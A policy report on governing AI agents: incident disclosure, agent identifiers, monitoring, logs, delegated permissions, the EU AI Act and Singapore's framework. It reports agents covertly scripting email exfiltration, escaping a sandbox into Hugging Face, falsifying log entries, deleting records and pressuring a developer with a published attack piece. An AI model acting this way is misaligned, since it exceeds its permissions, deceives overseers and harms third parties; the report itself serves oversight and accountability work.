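On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a deviation that hadn't harmed anyone. A few weeks earlier, an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It wrote them after a reset of its context (the text a model works from), but never ran them and sent no email. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may come from training models to resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, but says it is uncertain.

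Nobody's email leaked, so there may have been no victim to notify. But other developers who train their models in a similar way could still use the information, as could a firm deciding whether to connect an agent to its mail server. Publishing near misses also makes it harder for a company to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the harm. A prompt public report of how OpenAI's agents used strangers' Hugging Face accounts in May might have led someone to ask what would stop the agents next time.

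Hindustan Times, which reported the disclosure, doesn't explain why the scripts never ran, and the near miss is less informative without that explanation. If a monitor or a restriction stopped the agent, the safeguard worked, but if the agent moved on to something else, only luck protected the mailbox.

OpenAI published this incident while still unsure of the cause, a change from the summer. In September it discussed another incident only after a Reuters story, and then said the industry lacked "a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

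### Fast notice or complete notice

A company that has just found a breach has some reason to wait before notifying the affected organisation, because its first account may be wrong and a false alarm would waste the recipient's time. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents with its agents, and each had to work out whether the warning was real and how serious it was. If companies sent a warning for every suspicious transcript, agencies like Services Australia might start to skim them, as people skim approval prompts.

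A complete account can take a long time. In October OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day on searching about 50 petabytes of old data. A victim doesn't need the results of that search to protect itself. Services Australia needed to know which server the agent had entered, when and by what route, and it needed enough evidence to reproduce the flaw. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) describes the email that OpenAI eventually sent as five paragraphs long. It is hard to believe that the facts in it took 29 days to establish. The email offered supporting evidence on request, and the agency then spent days confirming the flaw for itself. An earlier email with the evidence attached would have given the agency more of what it needed to protect itself.

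Kwon drew much the same lesson, telling the committee that it is "better to inform even with partial information". He said that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, which had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. A partial notice has to be labelled as partial. Anthropic promised in July to correct its account if details changed, and they may have changed. Its post mentions no deleted records, but a later Hindustan Times summary says that Opus 4.7 deleted some. An organisation that relied only on the post might not have checked its backups.

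Telling the public is a different decision, because describing a flaw before its owner has fixed it helps attackers. Jack Nelson, the head of security at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that companies may often need to contact the people who use the software first. The company and the victim may then both prefer to stay silent. A fixed publication date would guard against that. According to an email from the minister's office, OpenAI was promising in September to publish incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure" and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, before Altman met Marles, but OpenAI decides when an incident is ready.

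A legal deadline would remove that discretion, though Australia hasn't yet said how long companies will have. The starting point matters as much as the length. If the clock starts when a company discovers a breach, the law would have covered the 29 days in which OpenAI knew about the portal and said nothing, but not the 54 days before that. It could also discourage companies from searching their old records, since they wouldn't have to report a breach they never found. The proposed protections for prompt reporting would weaken that incentive, but would also make companies somewhat less accountable. Requiring companies to review the records of high-risk runs within a set time would address the problem more directly.

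## Proposals for agent identifiers, monitoring and activity logs

A duty to review records helps only if the right records exist and someone can connect them to the harm. When agents broke into Hugging Face, the company could study what they had done but needed a week to learn whose agents they were. Services Australia had logs of its Medicare portal but no reason to search them until OpenAI emailed.

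*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to get information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. The paper calls for more study rather than immediate adoption, because companies and governments could use the same information to spy on people.

The paper uses "deployer" for the company that runs the agent and serves it to users, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. "Host" is a clearer word, because this company is often the agent's builder and is different from the firm that uses the agent.

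### What each measure records

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output that shows the recipient an agent is involved. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to a website. The simplest kind reveals only that some agent is acting. A more specific one points to a particular agent and links to an "agent card", which can list its goal, its permissions, test results for the underlying model, and the people and companies behind it. The host attaches the identifier. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to read it. For a payment, that might be the bank, the other party or both.

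Identifiers would mainly expose agents that act where they shouldn't or outside the permissions on their card. A regulator that received complaints about an agent running a financial scam could match the identifier in the transactions to the agent's card, then ask the host to investigate or shut the agent down. This works only if the agent reaches outsiders through channels the host controls. The agents that entered Hugging Face had already escaped OpenAI's sandbox, so their requests would probably have carried no identifier.

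Software would do most of the real-time monitoring. The host can run it because all the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the host's systems, and a shop or bank can monitor the requests it receives. This doesn't require storing the activity, just as a messaging service can delete abusive messages without archiving conversations. Monitoring suits clear rules, such as a ban on a certain tool. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a blog post summarising the paper, Chan suggests flagging payments above a set amount for the user to review. Such a monitor would probably not have caught the stand-in fruit fly, because the agent broke no written rule.

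Some deviations are visible only when several agents are monitored together. One agent raising a price looks normal, but several agents raising prices at the same time may indicate collusion. Chan and colleagues therefore want monitors to combine information from different agents. This approach would also have suited the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board.

Activity logs are records of an agent's inputs and outputs, and sometimes of changes to the agent itself. The host has the fullest log, while each website or tool provider logs its own interactions with the agent. Users, researchers and investigators might read these logs, in more or less detail depending on their purpose. Logs can reveal harms that emerge slowly, such as bias in a hiring agent that becomes apparent only after hundreds of decisions. To detect such harms, hosts may have to keep logs long after an agent has stopped,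 and combine the logs of both agents if a user starts a new agent with the old one's memory.

### One purchase from five positions

The measures could work together in the toner purchase, in which the agent ordered a €76 monthly subscription twice because the page froze. The agent's card would list the host, the firm and the task, the host's monitor would flag recurring payments, and both the host and the shop would keep logs.

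| | Identifier | Real-time monitoring | Activity log |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller** | Two subscriptions ordered by one agent, whose card lists a single cartridge | A second order within a minute, which it could question | Both orders and their times |
| **Host** | The identifier it attached | A recurring payment, then a click that looks like a retry | Every step, including the frozen page |
| **Firm (deployer)** | Nothing, unless the host or shop reports it | Alerts that the host passes on | Whatever its contract lets it see |
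| **Office manager (director)** | Nothing, unless the shop contacts her | A request to approve a monthly payment | The action trace, if she opens it |
| **Investigator** | The link between the shop's orders and the host's run | Which alerts went out and who answered them | Both logs, side by side |

The identifier is most useful to the investigator. The host's log contains two clicks and the shop's log contains two orders, but without an identifier the orders could have come from two colleagues who both needed toner. The shop is best placed to spot the duplicate in time to stop it, but it has little reason to look because it earns money from both subscriptions.

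The monitor helps only because someone thought to flag recurring payments. If the host flagged only payments above €500, both orders would go through without an alert. Either way, the firm is in a weak position because it depends on the host for nearly everything it can see, even though it chose the agent and pays the bill.

### Permissions that a seller can check

A shop that reads an agent's card still has to trust it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for it to verify that a particular person gave the agent particular powers. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which already let people log in to one website with an account from another or let a calendar app read their flight bookings. For the toner purchase, it would work like this:

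1. The manager logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token confirming who she is.
2. She registers the agent, or the builder's software does so for her. The agent has its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps its known limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how she can revoke it.
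4. The shop verifies the tokens before it accepts an order.

South and colleagues use the example of buying a flight. A traveller could paste her card number and a budget into the prompt, but the budget holds only if the model follows it and nobody tricks the model. They would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit.

A token that allowed only one-off purchases would let the shop refuse the subscription. But a limit of €80 per order wouldn't stop the duplicate, because each order costs €76. The shop would have to add up the orders and see that they came to €152. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (November 2026), a review, describes a design called Bounded Agents that tracks past actions and budgets to reject forbidden combinations. Even this might fail if the agent placed its second order with a different shop, unless the two shops or the card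 company shared a running total.

Few office managers can write machine-readable permissions. South and colleagues suggest that users describe the limits in ordinary language, then check the strict rules a language model produces from that description. This adds another approval prompt, but it comes before the run and covers many actions at once. Users may therefore examine it more carefully, as they seem to do with plans.

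A signed token would also be good evidence of what the director authorised. If the token excluded subscriptions and the shop accepted a subscription order anyway, nobody could fairly claim that the director had approved it. But if the form offered her only a broad option, "office purchases up to €5,000", her signature would appear to cover almost anything the agent did.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also discusses rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions. A standard way to cancel both toner subscriptions would help the manager more than a perfect record of how they came about. But shops may resist rollbacks because cancellations make demand harder to predict. Easy rollbacks would also give builders and users less reason to prevent mistakes, so the paper suggests insurance in which users bear part of the cost.

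### Agents without a host

These proposals work best when a host runs the agent. They work less well when a user downloads a model and runs it on her own computer or on rented servers, or builds an agent from several companies' systems so that none of them sees all of it. The 2024 paper suggests that providers of computing power could look for very large deployments and ask those customers to show that they have visibility measures in place. It also suggests that banks, websites and other services could turn away agents that lack an identifier.

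Chan and colleagues prefer to start with voluntary standards. They point to Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that helped to spread secure web connections by giving website owners free certificates. Free software for agent identifiers might help to spread their use in the same way. Courts or regulators could also be more lenient with users who had adopted the measures. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that none of this would do much about people who want to avoid detection.

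It would also miss many small cases. In February 2026 the software developer Scott Shambaugh said that an AI agent had published a "hit piece" about him to pressure him into accepting its changes to a shared software project. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (2026), an anonymous person later claimed to own the agent and to have given it only general instructions to contribute to such projects. A single agent that writes blog posts uses too little computing power to attract a provider's attention, and Shambaugh could not identify anyone to ask for an explanation.

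In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest "identity binding" for such situations. A trusted intermediary would hold the name of the person or company behind an agent and disclose it only for good reason, such as a legal claim. Number plates similarly let the authorities find a car's owner without displaying the owner's name. With identity binding, Shambaugh could have pursued a complaint even if the name of the agent's owner stayed private. But somebody would have to require the binding, and an owner who wanted to remain anonymous would look for a platform that didn't require it.

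*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to the account running it without requiring registration. Investigators would expose the agent to a "canary", a distinctive marker in text, and the company behind the model would search its records for that marker. Simple markers worked almost perfectly in tests where nobody tried to evade them. A more robust kind survives paraphrasing because it relies on meaning rather than exact wording. Filtering it out makes the agent worse at its task.

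Hugging Face could in principle have used a canary to ask the large AI companies whether the intruder was theirs. That would have identified OpenAI only if OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts. The method can't trace a model that runs entirely on its owner's computer, because no AI company has records of its activity.

### Four objections

Privacy is the most serious objection. If an agent books someone's travel, answers her email and manages her money, its log is close to a record of her life. Chan and colleagues want hosts to collect less when the stakes are low, and to limit how detailed the records are and how many each reader can see. A researcher might get only statistics, while an investigator who wants an identifiable user's log would need a compelling reason or a third party's approval.

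Deleting logs quickly protects privacy but can destroy evidence of incidents. When the 2024 paper appeared, Google's "no-logging" option for business customers kept records for 72 hours. With that limit, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had no logs left to search when they looked for the contractor-run break-ins and the Medicare breach. But those incidents happened in the companies' own research and test runs, where keeping logs for a long time doesn't reduce customers' privacy. So it seems reasonable to require much longer retention for tests than for a private person's agent.

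The second objection is that the measures would give a few companies too much power. A handful of firms dominate cloud computing, so asking them to watch for agents would let them observe much of society. If banks and shops accepted only agents from approved hosts, users would have to choose one of them, even if its agents served them badly or recorded more than necessary. Open standards reduce this risk. South and colleagues describe credentials that don't depend on one identity provider and that reveal only the facts a transaction needs. These credentials take more work to introduce than existing login systems.

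Identifiers can also be false, stolen or missing. Anyone can copy a plain text label, so a reliable identifier needs a cryptographic signature. Anyone who steals the agent's secret key can still sign as the agent. Even a genuine signature shows only where a request came from, not whether the agent is behaving well. Independent certification might fill that gap, but the 2025 paper cites the poor precedent of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without.

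Missing identifiers are harder to deal with, because an agent can use a website as a person would. Perplexity argues that its assistants work "just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for a user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon disagreed and threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent. Websites can refuse agents that identify themselves, which gives builders a reason to hide their agents. Chan and colleagues propose to reverse this incentive by offering separate channels that work better for agents than pages made for people. They warn that this may be possible only for a while, since agents are getting better at using ordinary websites.

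The cost objection applies more to reading records than to keeping them, as OpenAI's expensive search of its old data suggests. A host can use a cheaper model as a monitor, but that model will probably miss more. The host would also pay for records that mostly benefit others, so it is likely to keep fewer than would be best for society. It makes sense for an individual firm to start with measures that work even if nobody else adopts them. Monitoring its own agents and being able to undo their mistakes are useful immediately, whereas an identifier is useless until shops and banks recognise it.

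### What investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) addresses what happens after a failure. Reporting systems rely largely on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's browsing history or chain of thought. The paper calls for activity logs, documentation of the system, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. It also proposes that developers and deployers retain specified information and give it to investigators on request. Wijk and colleagues received such records for the Hugging Face attack, but only because OpenAI agreed to provide them.

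*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) lists what a full description of an agent may require, including its permissions, the state of its memory, the versions of its tools, its connections to other agents and the messages they exchanged. That much detail seems excessive for a duplicate toner order, but the July attack would be hard to understand without the messages. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats the amount of information a report should contain at each stage of an investigation as an open question, and describes the analysis of AI incidents as "nascent".

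Investigators also need to know what the overseer saw. The 2025 infrastructure paper suggests recording a user's explicit approval to make responsibility easier to assess. But a log that contains only "approved by user" could turn someone like the office manager with the clean-up script into a moral crumple zone. The log should also include the exact text of the approval prompt and how much of the script was on her screen.

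### What exists in late 2026

Companies have adopted parts of all three measures, mostly within their own systems. The parts that would let strangers check one another's agents remain largely proposals.

| Measure | Adopted by some companies | Mostly proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Published labels and network addresses; signed requests from ChatGPT Agent | An identifier for each agent, linked to its user and permissions |
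| Monitoring | Checks by hosts and by firms on their own agents | Joint monitoring of agents from different hosts |
| Logs | Action traces for users; banks' internal records | Shared rules on retention and investigators' access, apart from logging duties in EU law |
| Delegation | Ordinary logins that give apps limited access | Signed delegation tokens for agents |

The best survey of commercial products is the index by Staufer and colleagues, which covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. For 21 of them, the index records no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven agents published stable labels and network addresses that let a website recognise them. Six used labels resembling those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, so that a website could verify them with a published key. The signature confirms which product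 sent a request, but doesn't by itself establish who the user is or what she allowed.

Users can often see more of what an agent does than websites can. Ten agents displayed detailed action traces with their reasoning, and six summarized their reasoning without detailed traces. But 12 provided no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reached a limit. Builders disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23.

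The index relies on public documents and correspondence with companies, and only four companies sent substantive comments, so some builders may do more than they publish. It is also almost a year old and predates the summer's incidents and the monitoring rules OpenAI adopted after them.

More recent assessments suggest that shared systems have advanced slowly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* still describes authenticated delegation as a set of proposals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour "less mature". Participants in a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) didn't expect the industry to agree on good practice quickly, and they recommended minimum standards for authentication and accountability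 that work across platforms.

Several large and mid-sized US banks tightened controls on their own AI agents after studying the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report of 23 November. They restrict which systems agents can reach and are reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent and identify any processes it created. One source said that banks also need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it. The article relies mainly on unnamed sources and doesn't establish how many banks keep all of these records.

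Banks are also separating activity records more firmly from the agents, so that an agent can't alter the evidence of its own actions. This is a sensible response to the falsified entries in the July transcripts. It is also less of a burden for banks than it would be for most hosts, because a bank's records of its own agents protect its own money, whereas most hosts would be keeping records for the benefit of strangers.

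These records do little for outsiders, because a customer whose loan application an agent mishandles would still depend on the bank to find and disclose the error. Banks have also been blocking other companies' agents from customer accounts, which avoids having to identify those agents but prevents customers from choosing their own agent.

Banks are studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials. The workshop participants pointed out that most logging is designed on the assumption that an identifiable person is behind each action. If an agent used a loan officer's password, the log would record its actions as hers, and she would have to prove that she hadn't taken them.

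## The EU AI Act and Singapore's guidance: two ways of assigning duties

Banks mostly decide for themselves what to record about their agents. For some sensitive uses of AI, including credit scoring and recruitment, the EU's AI Act will set minimum requirements and divide duties between the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. Singapore has published more detailed advice on agents, but companies don't have to follow it.

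The Act calls these sensitive uses high-risk. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, gives CV screening and interview scoring as examples. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

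Some transparency rules already apply. According to the European Commission, since 2 August 2026 providers have had to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one directly. *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (Angene, 2026) explains that the Commission has published guidance on these rules. That guidance covers disclosure but doesn't settle what an agent's overseer should be able to see.

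### One recruitment agent, five articles

Suppose a software company builds a recruitment agent on a language model bought from a model developer. An employer uses the agent to search for candidates, rank applications, arrange interviews and send rejections. The employer asks one of its recruiters to oversee the agent. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

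The EU AI Act sets out the main duties in *Article 12* on logging, *Article 13* on information for deployers, *Article 14* on human oversight, *Article 25* on the supply chain and *Article 26* on deployers.

| Article | Who owes what to whom | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider must supply a system that can log relevant events, for its own use and the deployer's | The software company makes the agent record its searches, rankings and messages |
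| 13 | The provider owes the deployer clear instructions and a system whose output it can interpret | It warns the employer that rankings are less reliable for people with unusual careers |
| 14 | The provider owes the deployer a system that the overseer can understand, override and stop | It shows the recruiter the reasons for each ranking and gives her a stop button |
| 25 | The model's supplier and the provider must agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs | The model developer gives the software company test access and information about the model |
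| 26 | The deployer owes its overseers training, authority and support; it owes authorities and the provider warnings, and candidates notice | The employer trains the recruiter, reports problems and tells candidates about the AI |

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. Those systems must record, among other things, when each use began and ended and who verified the result. A recruitment log could therefore include every score the agent gave but omit the search terms that had already excluded most candidates.

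Article 26 requires the employer to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If Manifold's 70-day median is roughly right, that would have been long enough for investigators to find most of this year's publicly reported agent incidents. It may be too short to detect bias in hiring, because an employer that recruits graduates once a year could delete one year's logs before it has another year's to compare them with.

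### What the recruiter must be able to do

Article 14 lists five things that the system must enable an overseer to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies.
- Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.
- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
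- Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The list resembles Passi and Singh's four components of oversight, with automation bias added. It doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch or how quickly. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The software company could therefore program the agent to hold every rejection until a recruiter releases it, or merely instruct the employer to check rejections. The second option is cheaper for the software company because the employer's staff do the work.

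Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to someone with competence, training, authority and "the necessary support", so just naming an overseer is not enough. If the recruiter has four hours to review 3,000 applications, she can spend less than five seconds on each. Her employer would struggle to show that it had supported her, even if she had completed every training course.

The employer must also monitor the agent. If the employer has reason to think the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the agent and inform the provider and the authorities. It must tell candidates that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 also entitles people to ask for an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, which gives a rejected candidate some way to hold the employer to account.

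### A decision with no single output

The wording of Article 14 suits a program that ranks CVs better than an agent that runs the whole search. A recruiter can override a ranking, but many of the agent's choices never reach the recruiter as an output. If the agent searches for "software engineers" and misses a good candidate who calls herself a developer, she doesn't appear in any ranking, so the recruiter has nothing to override.

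Baum and colleagues argue that the models of oversight behind Article 14 come from systems with identifiable points where a person can step in. They also compare agents with human subordinates. A manager can delegate to a new recruiter partly because the recruiter picks up the organisation's values on the job and the manager can check her understanding in conversation. An agent doesn't reliably learn this way, so the employer has to tell it things that would go unsaid with a human recruiter, such as that a career break to care for a parent is not a weakness.

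They consider this kind of advance instruction arguably compatible with Article 14. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives some support for this view. Oversight measures should, where appropriate, include "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*. But Article 14 also requires that people can oversee a system effectively while it is in use, so an employer could hardly rely only on rules written in advance.

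An agent that sends messages can meet the requirement for a safe stop only if the software holds them long enough for someone to intervene. Without that delay, the recruiter could stop the agent halfway through sending 400 mistaken rejections and still be too late to prevent harm to the first 200 candidates. Some will have accepted other jobs by the time she apologises.

### When an office agent is asked to hire

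Many agents have no declared high-risk purpose. Suppose a small firm buys an agent for general office work, and the office manager asks it to choose ten people to interview from 300 CVs. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. It is unclear whether typing one request counts as such a change. If it does, the firm becomes responsible for the design, documentation and testing of a system it didn't build.

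The original builder must then cooperate. The Omnibus made this duty more specific. It includes providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing, where relevant. But the builder is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the firm with the provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

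Letting builders set limits is reasonable. A company that sells an agent for filing and invoices can't test every use a customer might think of, and a customer who ignores a clear warning deserves some of the blame. The exemption is harder to defend if the builder advertises the agent as able to do any office task and mentions the exclusion only in the terms. A builder that doesn't want its agent to screen applicants could make it refuse, or at least show a warning, when a user uploads a folder of CVs.

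### Private users and unreleased models

The Act's definition of a deployer, quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. Davidov, who temporarily lost his family photos, would therefore have had no deployer duties, such as keeping six months of logs, even if his agent had been high-risk. The exclusion is sensible for most private use, since requiring logs in a case like his would benefit nobody.

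But private users' agents can affect strangers. If a parent asks a general-purpose agent to choose among 40 babysitters, she isn't a deployer, and the agent's builder may never have offered it for recruitment. The babysitters then lack the protection that applicants to a company have, although their position is much the same. The anonymous owner of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh might also not count as a deployer if running it was a hobby.

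The Act also largely excludes builders' internal tests. The marked-up text of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's July test seems unlikely to count as real-world testing, even though its agents entered Hugging Face's servers, because OpenAI had intended to keep them in a sandbox.

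Article 55 places separate duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay and secure the models and their infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. These duties begin when a company places a model on the market, which The Next Web identifies as a gap because OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack.

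The gap may be slightly smaller than that suggests, because some of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The AI Office could perhaps have asked OpenAI about those agents' role. Still, it would be strange if a company's duty to report an attack depended on whether a few of the 700 agents ran on a commercial product.

An AI company may also use an unreleased model for its own coding. Even if this counts as putting a system into service, writing software isn't normally a high-risk use under the Act, so the oversight rules may not cover the agents with the deepest access to the company's systems.

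### Whom an employer has to warn

If an employer identifies a serious incident with a high-risk agent, Article 26 requires it to tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider has its own reporting duty under Article 73. As adopted in 2024, that article generally requires a report within 15 days after the company becomes aware of the incident, though the first report may be incomplete.

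That deadline is much shorter than the 29 days OpenAI took to tell Services Australia about the Medicare portal, although the Act would not have governed that incident. The deadline also would not help if a company hadn't read the relevant records.

Article 26 also does not require the employer to tell candidates that a serious incident harmed them, though the employer must tell them that it uses AI to assess them. Suppose a text-encoding fault makes the recruitment agent discard every application with an accented name. The employer might report this to the software company and a regulator while the candidates assume that someone better got the job. Other laws, such as those on discrimination or data protection, may help the candidates, but only if they suspect that something went wrong.

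### Advice from Singapore

In 2023, OpenAI proposed an early voluntary division of duties for agents. It divided them among the model developer, who makes the underlying model; the system deployer, who builds and runs the system around it; and the user, who starts the agent and gives it a goal. These terms don't match the Act's. The company that builds and hosts the recruitment agent would be the system deployer in OpenAI's terms but the provider under the Act. The Act's deployer would be the employer, which OpenAI would call the user. If a contract leaves monitoring to "the deployer" without defining the term, each company could reasonably think the other has agreed to do it.

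Singapore's guidance is more detailed. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the country's digital ministry, introduced it at Davos in January. IMDA, the state agency for digital development, revised it after comments from more than 60 companies. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and was updated in June. The framework adds platform providers and toolmakers to the supply chain, but mainly addresses organisations that want to deploy agents.

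Singapore's guidance recommends that organisations limit an agent's access before using it, keep people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and train its users. An agent's permissions shouldn't exceed those of the person who authorises it. If a recruiter isn't allowed to open employees' medical files, she shouldn't be able to have an agent open them for her.

IMDA also suggests how to divide duties within an organisation. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and monitor them, security teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report faults. In one example, the consultancy PwC uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. One person is accountable for the decision to use agents, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team maintains the system, and specialists check the drafts. Because the others also have named duties, it is harder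 to put all the blame on the person who approved the final text.

### Four occasions for approval

The framework recommends that agents ask for human approval on four kinds of occasion. In the recruitment example they might look like this:

| Occasion | Example |
|---|---|
| High stakes | The agent wants to reject a candidate |
| Irreversible action | The agent is about to email the rejection |
| Unusual behaviour | The agent tries to open the payroll database |
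| A limit chosen by the user | The recruiter has asked to see every applicant from inside the company |

Approval requests should be short but make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require the overseer to write down her reasons before approving or rejecting them. If no overseer is available, the agent shouldn't be able to proceed by default, a protection that Lemkin's code freeze lacked.

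One of the framework's case studies is close to the recruitment example. X0PA, a recruitment software company, leaves shortlisting and final selection to people. Its software shows them matching scores and the reasons for each ranking, and its training covers typical failures, such as misreading an unconventional career. IMDA gives no figures on how often recruiters overrule X0PA's agents or whether they are right to, so the case study is a useful description of a sensible design but not evidence that it works.

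Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in ordinary language before asking for approval. One explanation states that a backup command won't change the original database. The explanation is far easier to understand than the command, but if the same model writes both, it may repeat any mistake in the command.

### Measuring whether the overseer is awake

The framework's advice on auditing overseers is more specific than anything in Article 14. IMDA proposes that organisations track how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long each review takes. A low override rate may mean a reviewer is approving everything, and short review times may indicate fatigue or automation bias.

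These measures can miss a careless overseer. In an invented example, the agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A careful recruiter corrects 16 of the mistakes and wrongly overrides ten good recommendations, so she overrides 2.6% in total. An inattentive colleague who picks 26 recommendations at random has exactly the same override rate, but on average catches only about half a mistake:

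26 × (20 ÷ 1,000) = 0.52

The employer could tell the two recruiters apart by planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. If it added 20 applications with known mistakes, the careful recruiter would catch about 16 and her colleague probably none or one. The employer would have to do this without harming real applicants, for instance by using invented candidates.

### The researchers' version

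The 2026 Singapore Consensus has a different purpose from Singapore's guidance, despite the similar name. Its more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including academics, AI developers and government safety institutes, describe it as a scientific consensus on research priorities, not a policy document. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles. The principle on human oversight starts from the premise that people can't approve every action in a long chain.

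Under that principle, developers build the interfaces for oversight and the mechanisms that make an agent pause and ask for input. Deployers combine approval, monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight to suit the risk and reversibility of each action. When agents work across several organisations or hand tasks to other agents, whoever runs the software that coordinates them (the orchestration layer) should keep oversight coherent along the whole chain.

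The last duty fills a real gap. Suppose an employer uses one company's agent to find candidates, a second company's to rank them and a third's to conduct first interviews. At each stage, older candidates are 10% less likely to get through than younger ones. Each company might dismiss that as a small difference in its own data. Over the three stages, an older candidate's chance of getting through, relative to a younger one's, is:

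0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73%

Only someone who can follow candidates through the whole process will see that older people are 27% less likely to reach the end. The Act requires the employer to monitor each high-risk system it deploys, but has no separate role for the company that connects the agents. If that company is a software platform and not the employer, the Consensus gives the platform a task that the employer might not have the data to do.

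The companion report also recommends graduated autonomy, in which developers relax approval requirements as performance data show that an agent is reliable, instead of fixing its freedom in advance. This is reasonable, but a good record is weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent makes 1,000 rejections without a known mistake, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. Among 50,000 applicants, that would be 150 wrongful rejections. The record is even weaker evidence if nobody would have noticed the mistakes, as with the stand-in fruit fly.

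A good record can also make reviewers complacent, as it may have done in Tempe. An organisation that reduces the number of approvals should therefore check that people still respond properly to the ones that remain.

The framework and the Consensus aren't independent. IMDA staff helped to run and write the Consensus, whose section on oversight cites IMDA's four occasions for approval. The companion report is therefore only partly right to present the similarities among governments' and companies' rules as convergence.

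### Precision, enforcement and fit

| | EU AI Act | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Clear about which role owes each duty, vague about how much oversight is enough | Specific about approvals and audits, flexible about who does them |
| Enforcement | Legal duties backed by fines | Voluntary |
| Fit to agents | Covers listed high-risk uses; much of the wording concerns outputs | Covers any organisation that deploys agents; written for sequences of actions |

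The Act's main advantage is that it is binding. For most breaches of these duties, it allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a large company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. By contrast, Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that compliance with the framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. If an agent causes harm, compensation depends on other law.

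Voluntary advice tends to reach companies that already want to be careful. The Singapore Consensus observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability. That weakens the case for relying on guidance alone, since OpenAI and Anthropic already knew without government advice that a supposedly isolated test should be isolated.

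Guidance can change quickly. Singapore's IMDA published a substantially revised version within four months of the first, whereas the EU settled most of the Act's wording before companies used agents widely. The Act's vague wording can cover systems that nobody had in mind in 2024, but it also leaves companies unsure what they must do until regulators or courts decide.

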